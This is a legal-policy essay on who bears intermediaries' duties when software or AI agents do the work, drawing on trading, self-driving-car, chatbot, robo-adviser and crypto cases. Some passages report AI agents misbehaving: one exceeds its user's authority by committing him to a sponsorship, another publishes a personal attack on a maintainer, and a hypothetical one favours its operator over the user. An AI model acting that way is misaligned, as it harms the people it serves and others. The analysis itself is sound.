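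In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million and within days needed outside investors to rescue it. Before trading began, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the point where orders left its system. Knight had a firm-wide capital limit but had not connected it to the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating. It settled the case in October 2013 and paid $12 million.

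The fine was small compared with the loss, so it probably gave Knight little extra reason to be careful. The risk of losing $460 million in a morning was already a strong incentive to test its software, and it was not enough. This supports rules that require particular safeguards. A working limit on the account would have stopped the orders early, whether or not anyone read the emails.

The case was also simpler than future ones may be. The rule already made the broker responsible, so nobody had to decide whether to blame the technician, the programmers who wrote the old function or the software itself. Knight owned the system, employed the staff and bore most of the loss. A broker would still be responsible if a customer's algorithm went wrong, though it might then try to recover the money from the customer.

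### The dealer rule

In February 2024 the SEC returned to Schapiro's question about high-frequency firms and adopted a rule that would have made more of them register as "dealers". The 1934 Act defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, but only if they do so as part of "a regular business". The new rule defined that phrase by function, covering firms that regularly offered to both buy and sell the same security at or near the best prices, and firms that earned most of their revenue from the difference between buying and selling prices or from exchanges' payments for supplying liquidity. Firms with less than $50 million in assets were exempt.

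Registration would have required these firms to hold a minimum amount of capital, keep records for inspectors and join a self-regulatory body, but not to keep trading in a crisis. Even if the rule had survived, the specialist's affirmative obligation would have been the same as it was in 2010.

Private fund managers and crypto businesses challenged the rule in two cases in Fort Worth, Texas. On 21 November 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor vacated it in both. He held that the SEC had exceeded its authority because the 1934 Act distinguishes dealers, who do business with customers, from traders, who buy and sell only for themselves. The SEC appealed but dropped the appeal in February 2025, after its leadership changed.

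The judge had a point about customers, since many of a dealer's duties concern the fair treatment of clients, and a firm that trades only for itself has no clients. But capital requirements also protect other firms in the market, which may suffer if a large trader collapses. The rule's critics could fairly say that Congress should decide whether that risk justifies regulation, and Congress has not done so.

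The result also shows how much easier it has become for American regulators to reduce duties than to add them. In the Delta case, the court deferred to the SEC's reading of an unclear definition. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that wants to bring new firms into an old category can no longer count on that deference, so the SEC would probably need a new law to give high-frequency firms a duty to support the market. But its power to grant exemptions comes directly from the 1996 statute, which gives it a firm legal basis for creating another lighter status like the one in Regulation ATS.

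### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides up the duties of a car's driver. Drivers are not intermediaries, but automating their work raises much the same legal problem. Traffic law assumes that someone is driving. When software drives, a court could extend the old category of driver to the person in the front seat, even if that person was reasonably reading a book, or it could find that nobody was driving.

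The Act instead creates several new roles. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must agree to take responsibility for how it drives. This company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If its cars drive badly, the regulator can fine it, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false information about safety or withholds information it should have disclosed, and its senior managers can be criminally liable too.

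The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. That person cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They still have a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy, and must be fit to drive in case they need to take over. If a car has no such person, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

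If the car can't continue by itself, it may issue a "transition demand" for the person to take control. Once the time allowed for this has passed, the immunity ends and the person is responsible for the driving again. The immunity also does not protect someone who interferes with the system.

The Act avoids the main mistake at Hixon, where officials made road users responsible for avoiding the train without telling them. A transition demand must be easy to notice and leave enough time to respond, and the car must be able to cope safely if the person does not respond. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself. These protections depend on how well people react, since someone who has not been watching the road may need more than a few seconds to understand what is happening.

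People injured by a self-driving car do not have to prove which of these parties was at fault. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. It became law on 20 May 2024, but its main provisions need further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and that it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can yet claim the immunity of a user-in-charge, and people who use today's driver-assistance systems still count as drivers in law.

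### Choosing a status

A new legal category usually leaves the old one in place, so companies may choose whichever is less demanding. Regulation ATS explicitly offered trading systems this choice, and many became alternative trading systems, the category with fewer duties, rather than exchanges. By September 2009 alternative trading systems handled nearly a fifth of American share trading. About 32 of them were "dark pools", which do not publish their customers' orders. The CFTC and SEC explained that alternative trading systems, unlike exchanges, did not have to disclose their services or fees to the public.

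This secrecy allowed at least one system to mislead its customers. Pipeline, a dark pool, told large investors that it matched them with one another. In 2011 the SEC found that a trading firm owned by Pipeline's parent company had been on the other side of most of their trades. Pipeline paid a $1 million penalty. The SEC did not require systems that trade listed shares to publish detailed accounts of their operations and conflicts of interest until 2018, two decades after it created the category.

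But some companies chose to become exchanges despite the extra duties. BATS, which began as an alternative trading system, became an exchange in 2008, and its competitor Direct Edge followed in 2010. An exchange can publish its own prices in the national data feed and share the revenue from it, which for a large system may be worth more than the cost of the extra duties. Lawmakers can therefore encourage companies to accept a status with more duties by attaching valuable rights to it. The SEC also kept the power to make a dominant system register as an exchange, although in 1998 it did not think any system needed to.

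Companies may also try to influence what the categories contain. In the Delta litigation, the established exchanges wanted the old category to cover a newcomer because that category's duties would have put the newcomer out of business. Easterbrook observed that such competitors would sue only if winning would "break their rivals' kneecaps". When the NYSE replaced its specialists, the exchange drafted the lighter duties for its own members, though the SEC had to approve them. The British Act faces similar pressure. Parliament required self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers but left much of the detail to later rules, and the companies that build the cars know most about what those rules will mean.

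New categories also tend to arrive late. Fourteen years passed between the first proposals for the Delta system and Regulation ATS. Britain started earlier. Its law commissions began a review in 2018, before any car on sale there could legally drive itself. Lawmakers who start early have to guess how the technology will develop. For example, the user-in-charge category is useful only if manufacturers sell cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then need a person to take over.

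Delay does less harm when the old duty continues until the new category takes effect. British drivers remain responsible for their cars until the immunity begins, so an injured pedestrian can still hold the driver responsible, however long the government takes. But the Delta system operated without an exchange's duties while the SEC and the courts argued about its status. High-frequency trading firms also took over much of the specialists' work without taking on their obligations.

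## Who bears the duty once a machine does the work

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a named company to answer for a self-driving car. Most laws about intermediaries are older and place the duty on whoever does the work, but a machine cannot owe a legal duty.

Suppose a bank's app recommends a risky fund to a customer who can't afford to lose the money. The recommendation triggers a duty to check that the fund is suitable. That duty could fall on the bank, the company that wrote the software, the customer who tapped "accept", or the employee who approved the app. It could also fall on several of them at once, so holding the bank responsible need not release the software company.

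### The company that deploys the machine

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused.

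In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

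The result was plainly right, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts need not follow it. The decision also rests on negligence, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada failed to take reasonable care. The airline made this easy by offering no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company with records of thorough testing might have had a defence, even though its customer would have lost the same money.

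Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable to the publisher, which was not its customer, and granted an interim injunction, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges distinguished the summaries from ordinary search results because a summary is new content and not just a link to someone else's.

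The court was also worried about a gap in protection, as the EU's judges had been in the SCHUFA case. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* explains that victims could not sue the websites Google's software drew on, because those websites had not made the false statements, and could not effectively sue Google under the existing rules either. The ruling closes that gap, though an interim injunction stops a statement without compensating anyone for it.

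Under European investment law, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must assess whether its recommendations suit the client. The regulation, reproduced in *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, places this responsibility on the firm and provides that it "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". EIOPA's *Automated advice* contains a parallel rule for insurance-based investments.

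The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, has closed some ways around the rule. Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), a disclaimer does not change the service a firm provides or the duties it owes. Firms should not ask clients to confirm that a product is suitable, because that would suggest the client made the assessment. They must also explain exactly how far people are involved in an automated service and whether the client can speak to a person. The lorry driver at Hixon lacked this kind of information, because nobody had told him that the crossing keeper's check no longer existed. In a later statement, ESMA (2024) added that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

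This rule is better for clients than the reasoning in Moffatt's case because the firm cannot use the software to justify a lower standard. But it binds only investment firms, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that recommends a fund may owe no duty under it.

What the duty requires may change even though the same party bears it. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) asks whether the detailed rules on suitability need amending to fit a wider reform, and sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the answer. The reform, which the Commission expects to apply from July 2029, introduces "simple advice" on low-cost, diversified and uncomplicated products. Firms giving this advice will not have to ask about a client's knowledge and experience. Simple advice seems easy to automate, so many clients of automated services may get a shorter assessment, though the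 firm will still be responsible for it.

### Why a program is not an agent

Air Canada would probably have lost even if its chatbot had been a human agent, because companies are generally responsible for what their representatives tell customers. American law does not treat a program as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

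Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a legal agent must be a person who consents to act for someone else and under that person's control. Software cannot consent, and it has no money to pay for its mistakes. In their example, a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50. That risk gives a human agent a reason to keep to the limit that software does not have.

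Treating a program as an instrument prevents a company from blaming the program, but it can weaken the company's duty. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work, even if it chose and trained them well. A program can't be careless in the legal sense, so when it replaces an employee, the company no longer has an employee's carelessness to answer for. The customer may instead have to prove that the company was careless in choosing or testing the program. A bank's customer could therefore find it harder to sue over a wrong answer from software than over the same answer from a clerk.

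Legislators can require a company to meet the standard that would apply if a person had done the work. The EU's suitability rule does roughly that for investment firms. Without such a rule, a court could reach the same result by asking whether a machine's answer would have been careless if a clerk had given it.

### Loyalty and the robo-adviser

A judge can assess whether the duty of care was met by comparing a program's work with a competent person's. This comparison works less well for the duty of loyalty, because a program has no interests of its own to put ahead of the client's.

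The problem arose with robo-advisers, services that question clients online and then use software to choose and manage their investments. In 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division suggested that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries, whom the law requires to act loyally for others. The regulator was concerned that these services learned little about their clients and often tried to disclaim responsibility.

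In February 2017 guidance, the SEC's staff took a more practical view, saying that robo-advisers registered as investment advisers owed the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser. They should explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, follow up on inconsistent answers, and test and monitor the software. Under this approach, the company owes the duty of loyalty and has to design its program to meet it.

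A case against the broker Charles Schwab shows why the company should be held responsible. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as free of advisory fees, but the service kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients that it had set the cash levels to seek the best returns, while its own data showed that the cash would leave them worse off under most market conditions. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

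People at Schwab had chosen the cash levels that the software applied to every client, so nobody had to decide whether the algorithm was loyal. Automation may have made the conflict of interest easier to prove, since a human adviser who favours the firm's products might do so differently with each client and leave few records.

But the SEC's case was about misleading statements, not about holding the cash itself. A company can meet much of its duty of loyalty by disclosing a conflict, but disclosure helps only the clients who read and understand it.

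AI agents could make such conflicts harder to notice. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. The user has paid less than the limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. If the agent is software, a court would have to find the duty in the operator's relationship with the user, and many operators' terms of service say little about such a duty.

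### What the programmer knew

Other legal rules depend on what somebody knew. For example, a bank must report a customer when it suspects money laundering, and a trader may not knowingly exploit someone else's serious mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to apply the second rule to a program.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017 a fault left its platform with hardly any offers to trade. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that normally based its prices on other traders' offers. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers, and the program sold ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it.

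Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The trades were automatic on both sides, so no person had been thinking about the price at the time. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program up to the trades. The programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not been planning to exploit anyone's error, so the sales stood and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

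The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do. It has an unwelcome effect on intermediaries' duties, because the less a company's programmers foresee, the less the company counts as knowing about its own transactions. A bank could replace the clerks who used to notice odd payments and then say, truthfully, that nobody suspected anything. Mance's question would work better here, because the bank would have to report whatever a reasonable clerk with the same information would have found suspicious.

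*Operational Agency* proposes a different solution for AI systems that plan their own steps. A court would treat observable features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it pursued would be evidence of their intent, its predictions evidence of their foresight, and its safety measures evidence of the care its makers took. The safety measures are the most convincing evidence, since people chose them and usually kept records. A system's goals are weaker evidence of what its developer wanted, particularly if they emerged during training.

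### The developer

Organizations that deploy automated systems are the obvious defendants because customers deal with them, but the companies that develop the software may also be liable. A U.S. federal judge has allowed claims to proceed against Workday, a vendor of hiring software, and Britain plans to hold a company responsible for how each self-driving car drives.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that bars anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. The law does not specify how to divide the loss between developer and user.

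Blycha, Myint and colleagues report in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that California has also sued a developer directly. It filed its case against the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the state succeeds, a developer could be responsible for harm that occurs before any deployer has bought the product.

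Two proposals from 2026 would give developers duties of loyalty as well. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from the fact that developers can still change an AI assistant's personality, memory and goals after a user has begun to rely on it. The user has no access to the training data or monitoring, and so cannot check whose interests the assistant serves. Lange concedes that control and reliance are not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers also control much of their employees' lives without being fiduciaries. In Lange's view, the duty comes from an undertaking to act for the user, which a developer gives by designing a product that appears attentive to the user's interests and invites trust, even if the contract disclaims it.

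On this account, a developer owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour. If one company trains a model and another deploys it, each owes these duties in the areas it controls. For example, the company that sets the training objectives must do so loyally, and the company that monitors conversations must do so with care. The account does not necessarily apply to a model that users download and run themselves.

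Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would impose a similar standard on the companies that design and deploy conversational AI. If a user asked about small-business loans, a company that had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose that. Erickson considers the objection that AI is a tool and, like a hammer, cannot be a fiduciary, and replies that the company would owe the duty. This answer is sound and matches the SEC's for robo-advisers.

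Erickson gives a less complete reply to the objection that the standard is impractical. Law firms and doctors do manage to comply with fiduciary duties, but a law firm can turn away a client whose interests conflict with another client's, while an AI company may serve both sides of thousands of disputes at once. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another objection in 2019, against a similar proposal for social media companies. A company that earns money from advertising and owes duties to its shareholders may not be able to put its users first, and calling it a fiduciary could make it look more trustworthy than it is.

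The standard would also be very broad. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone uses it for months, customises it and entrusts it with personal information. That describes a large share of ordinary chatbot use, most of which has little in common with consulting a lawyer. A narrower rule covering recommendations to spend, borrow or invest would be easier to enforce and would catch the conflicts of interest most likely to cost users money.

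### The user

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In Yao's account, the agent struck a deal with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman slept, committing Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

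If the agent had been human, the law would have had several ways to share the loss. Heyneman might not have been bound by a deal he had not authorised, unless he had led the businessman to believe that he had. The agent might have had to compensate the businessman for claiming authority they lacked. With software, the loss has to fall on the user, the businessman or the developer, and treating the program as the user's instrument suggests that the user should bear it.

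Yao thinks this is too simple. Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means, so the question is whether Heyneman had accepted a plan that included the sponsorship. A court could check the log of his interaction with the agent. Yao would require a reasonably designed agent to confirm important constraints with its user and to keep such a log. This would give developers a good reason to build in a pause before any large payment. The businessman is harder to accommodate, since he could not see the log when he made the deal.

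Users deserve less sympathy when they hand over control without checking the results. Yao also describes a software maintainer who rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent in February 2026. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly let it write a blog on its own and had not read the post before it appeared. The operator may not have wanted the attack, but had chosen to let software publish statements about real people unchecked.

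A user's profession may also impose the duty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned the cases. The judge found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. This finding is easy to justify because the lawyers had agreed to check what they filed, and they would have discovered the problem by looking up the cases.

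### The person who signs off

Many companies and legislatures respond to automation by assigning a named person to approve its results. The reserved roles for clinicians in California and Texas work this way. The arrangement gives a regulator someone to question, but it protects the public only if the approver notices when the machine is wrong.

Recent experiments suggest that human reviewers often don't correct a machine's biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one race, participants followed them in up to about 90% of cases. These were online participants rather than recruiters, so the result may exaggerate what happens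 in actual hiring.

But professional experience may not help much. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions, and reported in 2025 that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In a small trial in Pakistan the same year, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%, while those whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 85%.

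None of these experiments reproduced the consequences of real work. A doctor who could lose a licence might check more carefully than a volunteer. But real reviewers also face pressures the volunteers did not. Someone who has to approve 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, and may have to justify every disagreement with the machine to a manager.

ESMA lists overreliance on AI, by firms as well as clients, among the risks of using it in investment services.

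In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its makers.

A common example is the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, who was hit by an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. *Operational Agency* notes that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. But they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its failure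 to guard against inattention, which is a predictable result of watching a machine that usually works.

Elish's argument supports matching blame to control, but it doesn't rule out named reviewers. The lawyers in *Mata* had time to check the citations, knew how to check them and could have refused to file the brief. A reviewer with 90 seconds and no access to the machine's reasons has less control. If a company gives its reviewers too little time or authority to disagree, the company should be responsible for the errors they miss. The company can test its reviewers by inserting files with known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

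### Software without an operator

A company or a person ran each machine discussed so far, but some blockchain programs keep working after their developers have given up control of them. In guidance from May 2019, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces the rules against money laundering, compared such "decentralised applications" to kiosks that exchange cryptocurrency for cash. If an application accepts and transmits money, the duties of a money transmitter may apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. Writing and publishing the software does not by itself make someone a money transmitter.

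This test clearly ties the duty to a function, but it leaves nobody to comply if an application has no owner or operator. Tornado Cash seemed to be an example. It pooled users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders could not tell which deposit matched which withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter its core programs. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, forbidding Americans to use the programs. The Treasury alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used Tornado Cash to launder billions of dollars.

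In November 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for a group of users who had challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreigners, but the court held that programs nobody could own, alter or stop others from using were not property. It accepted that the Treasury's concerns were legitimate but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

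Meanwhile, prosecutors in New York charged one of the developers, Roman Storm, alleging that he and his colleagues had run a business, with a website that most customers used and a token that rose in value with the service. Storm argued that he never controlled anyone's money. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the trial judge to overturn the conviction.

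The two cases can be reconciled because the Fifth Circuit decided what counts as property under a sanctions law and did not rule out duties for the people around Tornado Cash. The core programs had no operator, but the website's operators could have refused customers or closed the site. They can therefore have a duty to screen customers even if that duty can't apply to the programs. Developers face the risk that prosecutors may treat writing software as running a business. FinCEN's distinction between the two is a sensible protection, though Storm's conviction suggests that people who do both cannot count on it.

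### Duties for the machine itself

If no person is well placed to bear a duty, the law might impose it on the machine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, even when their users want them to break it. An agent loyal only to its user could become what the paper calls an "AI henchman", committing fraud or hacking for anyone who asks. A human employee might refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of prison. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without legal rights, so it does not require treating them as persons. The paper suggests starting with high-stakes uses such as government, where an agent that followed illegal orders could be especially dangerous.

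Many gatekeeping duties depend on a professional's willingness to refuse improper requests, and a company that replaces its accountants with compliant software removes that protection. An agent that can refuse such requests would address this loss. Refusal also prevents the harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Of Kraakman's gatekeepers, such an agent most resembles the bouncer.

The main objection is that a duty needs a remedy, and nobody can get one from an AI agent. The proposal is therefore most useful as a standard for the developer, who could be liable for supplying an agent that does not refuse. It would also be hard to apply, because laws are often unclear and differ between countries. An agent would have to act in some doubtful cases to be of any use to a lawyer defending an unpopular client, but it would not restrain anybody if it resolved every doubt in its user's favour.

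Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. They point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. Under their design, software would check each action against machine-readable legal terms and record the result, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. For example, an airline could look up whom to pursue if a customer's agent broke a contract.

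A registry would help most with identifying who bears the duty, but it would do little about unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they have not yet tested the design in practice. They hope that organisations will admit only registered agents to their systems, which might work for banks and airlines but would not stop someone from using an unregistered agent to send threats.

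Registration also doesn't ensure that the registered owner can pay. A company could register a risky agent to a subsidiary with no assets. *Operational Agency* describes a similar problem in Roman law, where enslaved people had no legal personality but could trade using a fund their master had set aside. Creditors could claim against the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the transaction. A modern registry could require owners to back each agent with a fund or an insurance policy, with full liability for anything they had instructed it to do. The amount would have to reflect the harm the agent could do, which is hard to estimate in advance.

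## Should duties follow function when the intermediary is an AI agent?

Suppose a borrower in Britain asks a general-purpose AI agent to find a cheaper mortgage. The agent reads the borrower's bank statements, compares 40 loans and recommends a five-year fixed rate. It then submits the application and pays the £999 fee from the borrower's account. The lender pays the agent's provider £400 for the referral. Three years later the borrower has to move for work and learns that repaying the loan early will cost £6,000. The agent had not asked about plans to move, as a competent broker would have.

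If a human broker had made this mistake, the borrower could have complained and claimed compensation. The argument for treating the agent's provider in the same way has five premises:

1. A broker's duties exist because of the work a broker does.
2. The AI agent does that work.
3. The duties would still protect people if the provider owed them.
4. Somebody is able to carry them out.
5. Courts or regulators may apply them to the provider without new legislation.

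If all five are true, the provider should owe the same duties as a broker. If only the last is false, the duties are still worth having, but a legislature has to impose them.

### Activities and firms

Financial regulators have long debated whether to regulate what firms do or the firms themselves. People who prefer to regulate activities often use the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". On this view, a technology company that arranges loans should follow the same rules as a bank that arranges them.

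Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, complain that imprecision has made such slogans hard to interpret. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains an activity on its own, and an entity-based rule as one that constrains a combination of activities within a firm. They consider activity-based rules justified when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it do not, and entity-based rules justified when a firm's failure causes its activities to fail too.

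They were writing about financial stability, but the distinction also helps to sort a broker's duties. The mortgage advice was bad even though the provider was financially healthy, so the duty to ask about moving belongs to the activity, as do a broker's duties of care and loyalty. The duty to hold capital depends at least as much on the condition of the firm, because a borrower can't collect compensation from an insolvent provider, however good its advice usually was.

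A large technology company may also create risks by combining activities. GARP's *How to Regulate Big Tech* quotes Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, as seeing "a strong case for relying more, and not less, on entity-based rules". The bank's *Big techs in finance* also suggests shifting the balance towards such rules in some policy areas. The mortgage agent's provider may also handle the borrower's email and shopping, so it could know about a redundancy notice before the borrower has told anyone. A rule about mortgage advice would not stop the provider from using that information to sell something else.

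A legislature can impose duties on a whole firm because of the combination of functions it performs. Those duties still depend on function, so imposing them on the whole firm does not justify a return to form-based tests.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev seem right to reject the common view that well-structured activity-based rules, which apply equally to everyone who does the same work, necessarily produce fair competition. A two-person brokerage and an AI agent with a million users may both arrange mortgages, but the same capital requirement would be too heavy for the brokerage or far too light for the agent.

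### Neutral rules with unequal effects

From the borrower's point of view, the agent did a broker's work. It gathered information, recommended a loan and dealt with the lender. But a good broker also does things that are harder to describe, such as noticing that a client seems unsure or refusing to enter an income figure that looks false. A provider could build an agent that copies the visible steps and leaves out the rest. A court should therefore compare the agent's work with everything a competent broker would have done, including asking whether the borrower planned to move.

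Regulators often say their rules are technology neutral, meaning that the rules apply in the same way whatever tools people use. But a rule with neutral wording can still affect people and machines very differently, particularly if it depends on somebody's state of mind. In American futures markets, for example, "spoofing" means bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Lawyers writing on LexBlog point out that it is unclear who has this intent when an autonomous system places and withdraws orders by its own logic. In December 2024 the staff of the CFTC, the futures regulator, reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI, but did not explain how the intent requirement would work. A human trader could therefore face a penalty for orders that a machine could place without anyone breaking the rule.

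Disclosure rules have a similar weakness. Before a borrower commits to a mortgage, the lender must set out the main terms in writing, including any charge for early repayment. If the agent handles the application, these terms may go straight to the agent, and the lender will have complied even though no human has read about the charge.

A neutral rule can also fail to address the risk it was written for, as American rules on "brokered deposits" show. These deposits are money that a middleman places with a bank, and they tend to leave quickly when another bank offers a higher rate. The law addresses this risk by restricting the banks that take such deposits, which works as long as the banks can tell when a middleman is involved. If thousands of customers use AI agents to move their savings to whichever bank pays most, the banks may see only ordinary customers opening and closing accounts.

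Some critics conclude that legislators should name technologies more often. The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in 2010 against technology-neutral surveillance laws. An advantage of naming a technology in a law is that legislators must revisit the law when the technology changes. But they may take years, and people have no protection in the meantime.

It would be better to apply the same duty whether a person or an AI agent does the work, and adapt what the duty requires. Anyone who arranges a mortgage would have to make sure the borrower knows the main terms. A company that uses an AI agent would therefore have to show the borrower the early repayment charge and wait for a reply before the agent submits anything. The SEC's market access rule for brokers works in much the same way.

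### Half a million borrowers

Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability are a good way to check whether a duty to refuse improper requests would still protect people when one provider has millions of customers.

Suppose the borrower wants to overstate their income. Penalties do not reliably deter this, because a borrower who can't repay the loan probably can't pay a fine either. The provider has little incentive to prevent the overstatement, because it earns £400 only if the loan goes through. These two conditions for liability hold however many customers the provider has.

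Scale makes it easier to meet the other conditions, which concern the gatekeeper's reliability and the cost of detection. A borrower whose broker refuses to submit a false figure can try other brokers until one agrees. An AI provider with millions of users can apply one policy to all of them and spread the cost of checking over many loans. But the borrower might switch to a rival agent or run a downloaded model, and a trick that gets past the software will work for everyone who hears about it.

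The burden on innocent people can also be heavier when one company makes so many of the decisions. If its agent wrongly treats irregular income as suspicious, it may turn away honest self-employed borrowers across the country, who could once have gone to another broker with better judgment.

Repeated errors also affect whether borrowers can get compensation. Suppose 5,000 brokers each arrange 100 mortgages a year, and each mortgage has a 1% chance of a mistake that costs the borrower £1,000. About 5,000 of the 500,000 borrowers will lose a total of £5 million each year. If the mistakes are independent, the number who lose money will almost always be between 4,800 and 5,200. Each broker faces about one claim a year, which an insurer can easily cover.

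Now suppose one AI agent arranges all 500,000 mortgages. In 99 years out of 100 it makes no mistakes, and in the other year it makes the same mistake on every mortgage. On average, 5,000 borrowers a year still lose money, but losses in the bad year total £500 million. A provider that had set aside £10 million, twice the average annual loss, could repay its customers only 2% of their losses.

Real software falls between these extremes, but the example shows why a broker's duty of care is not enough without more capital or insurance. The amount should depend on how many people rely on the same software, and an entity-based rule would be a good way to set it.

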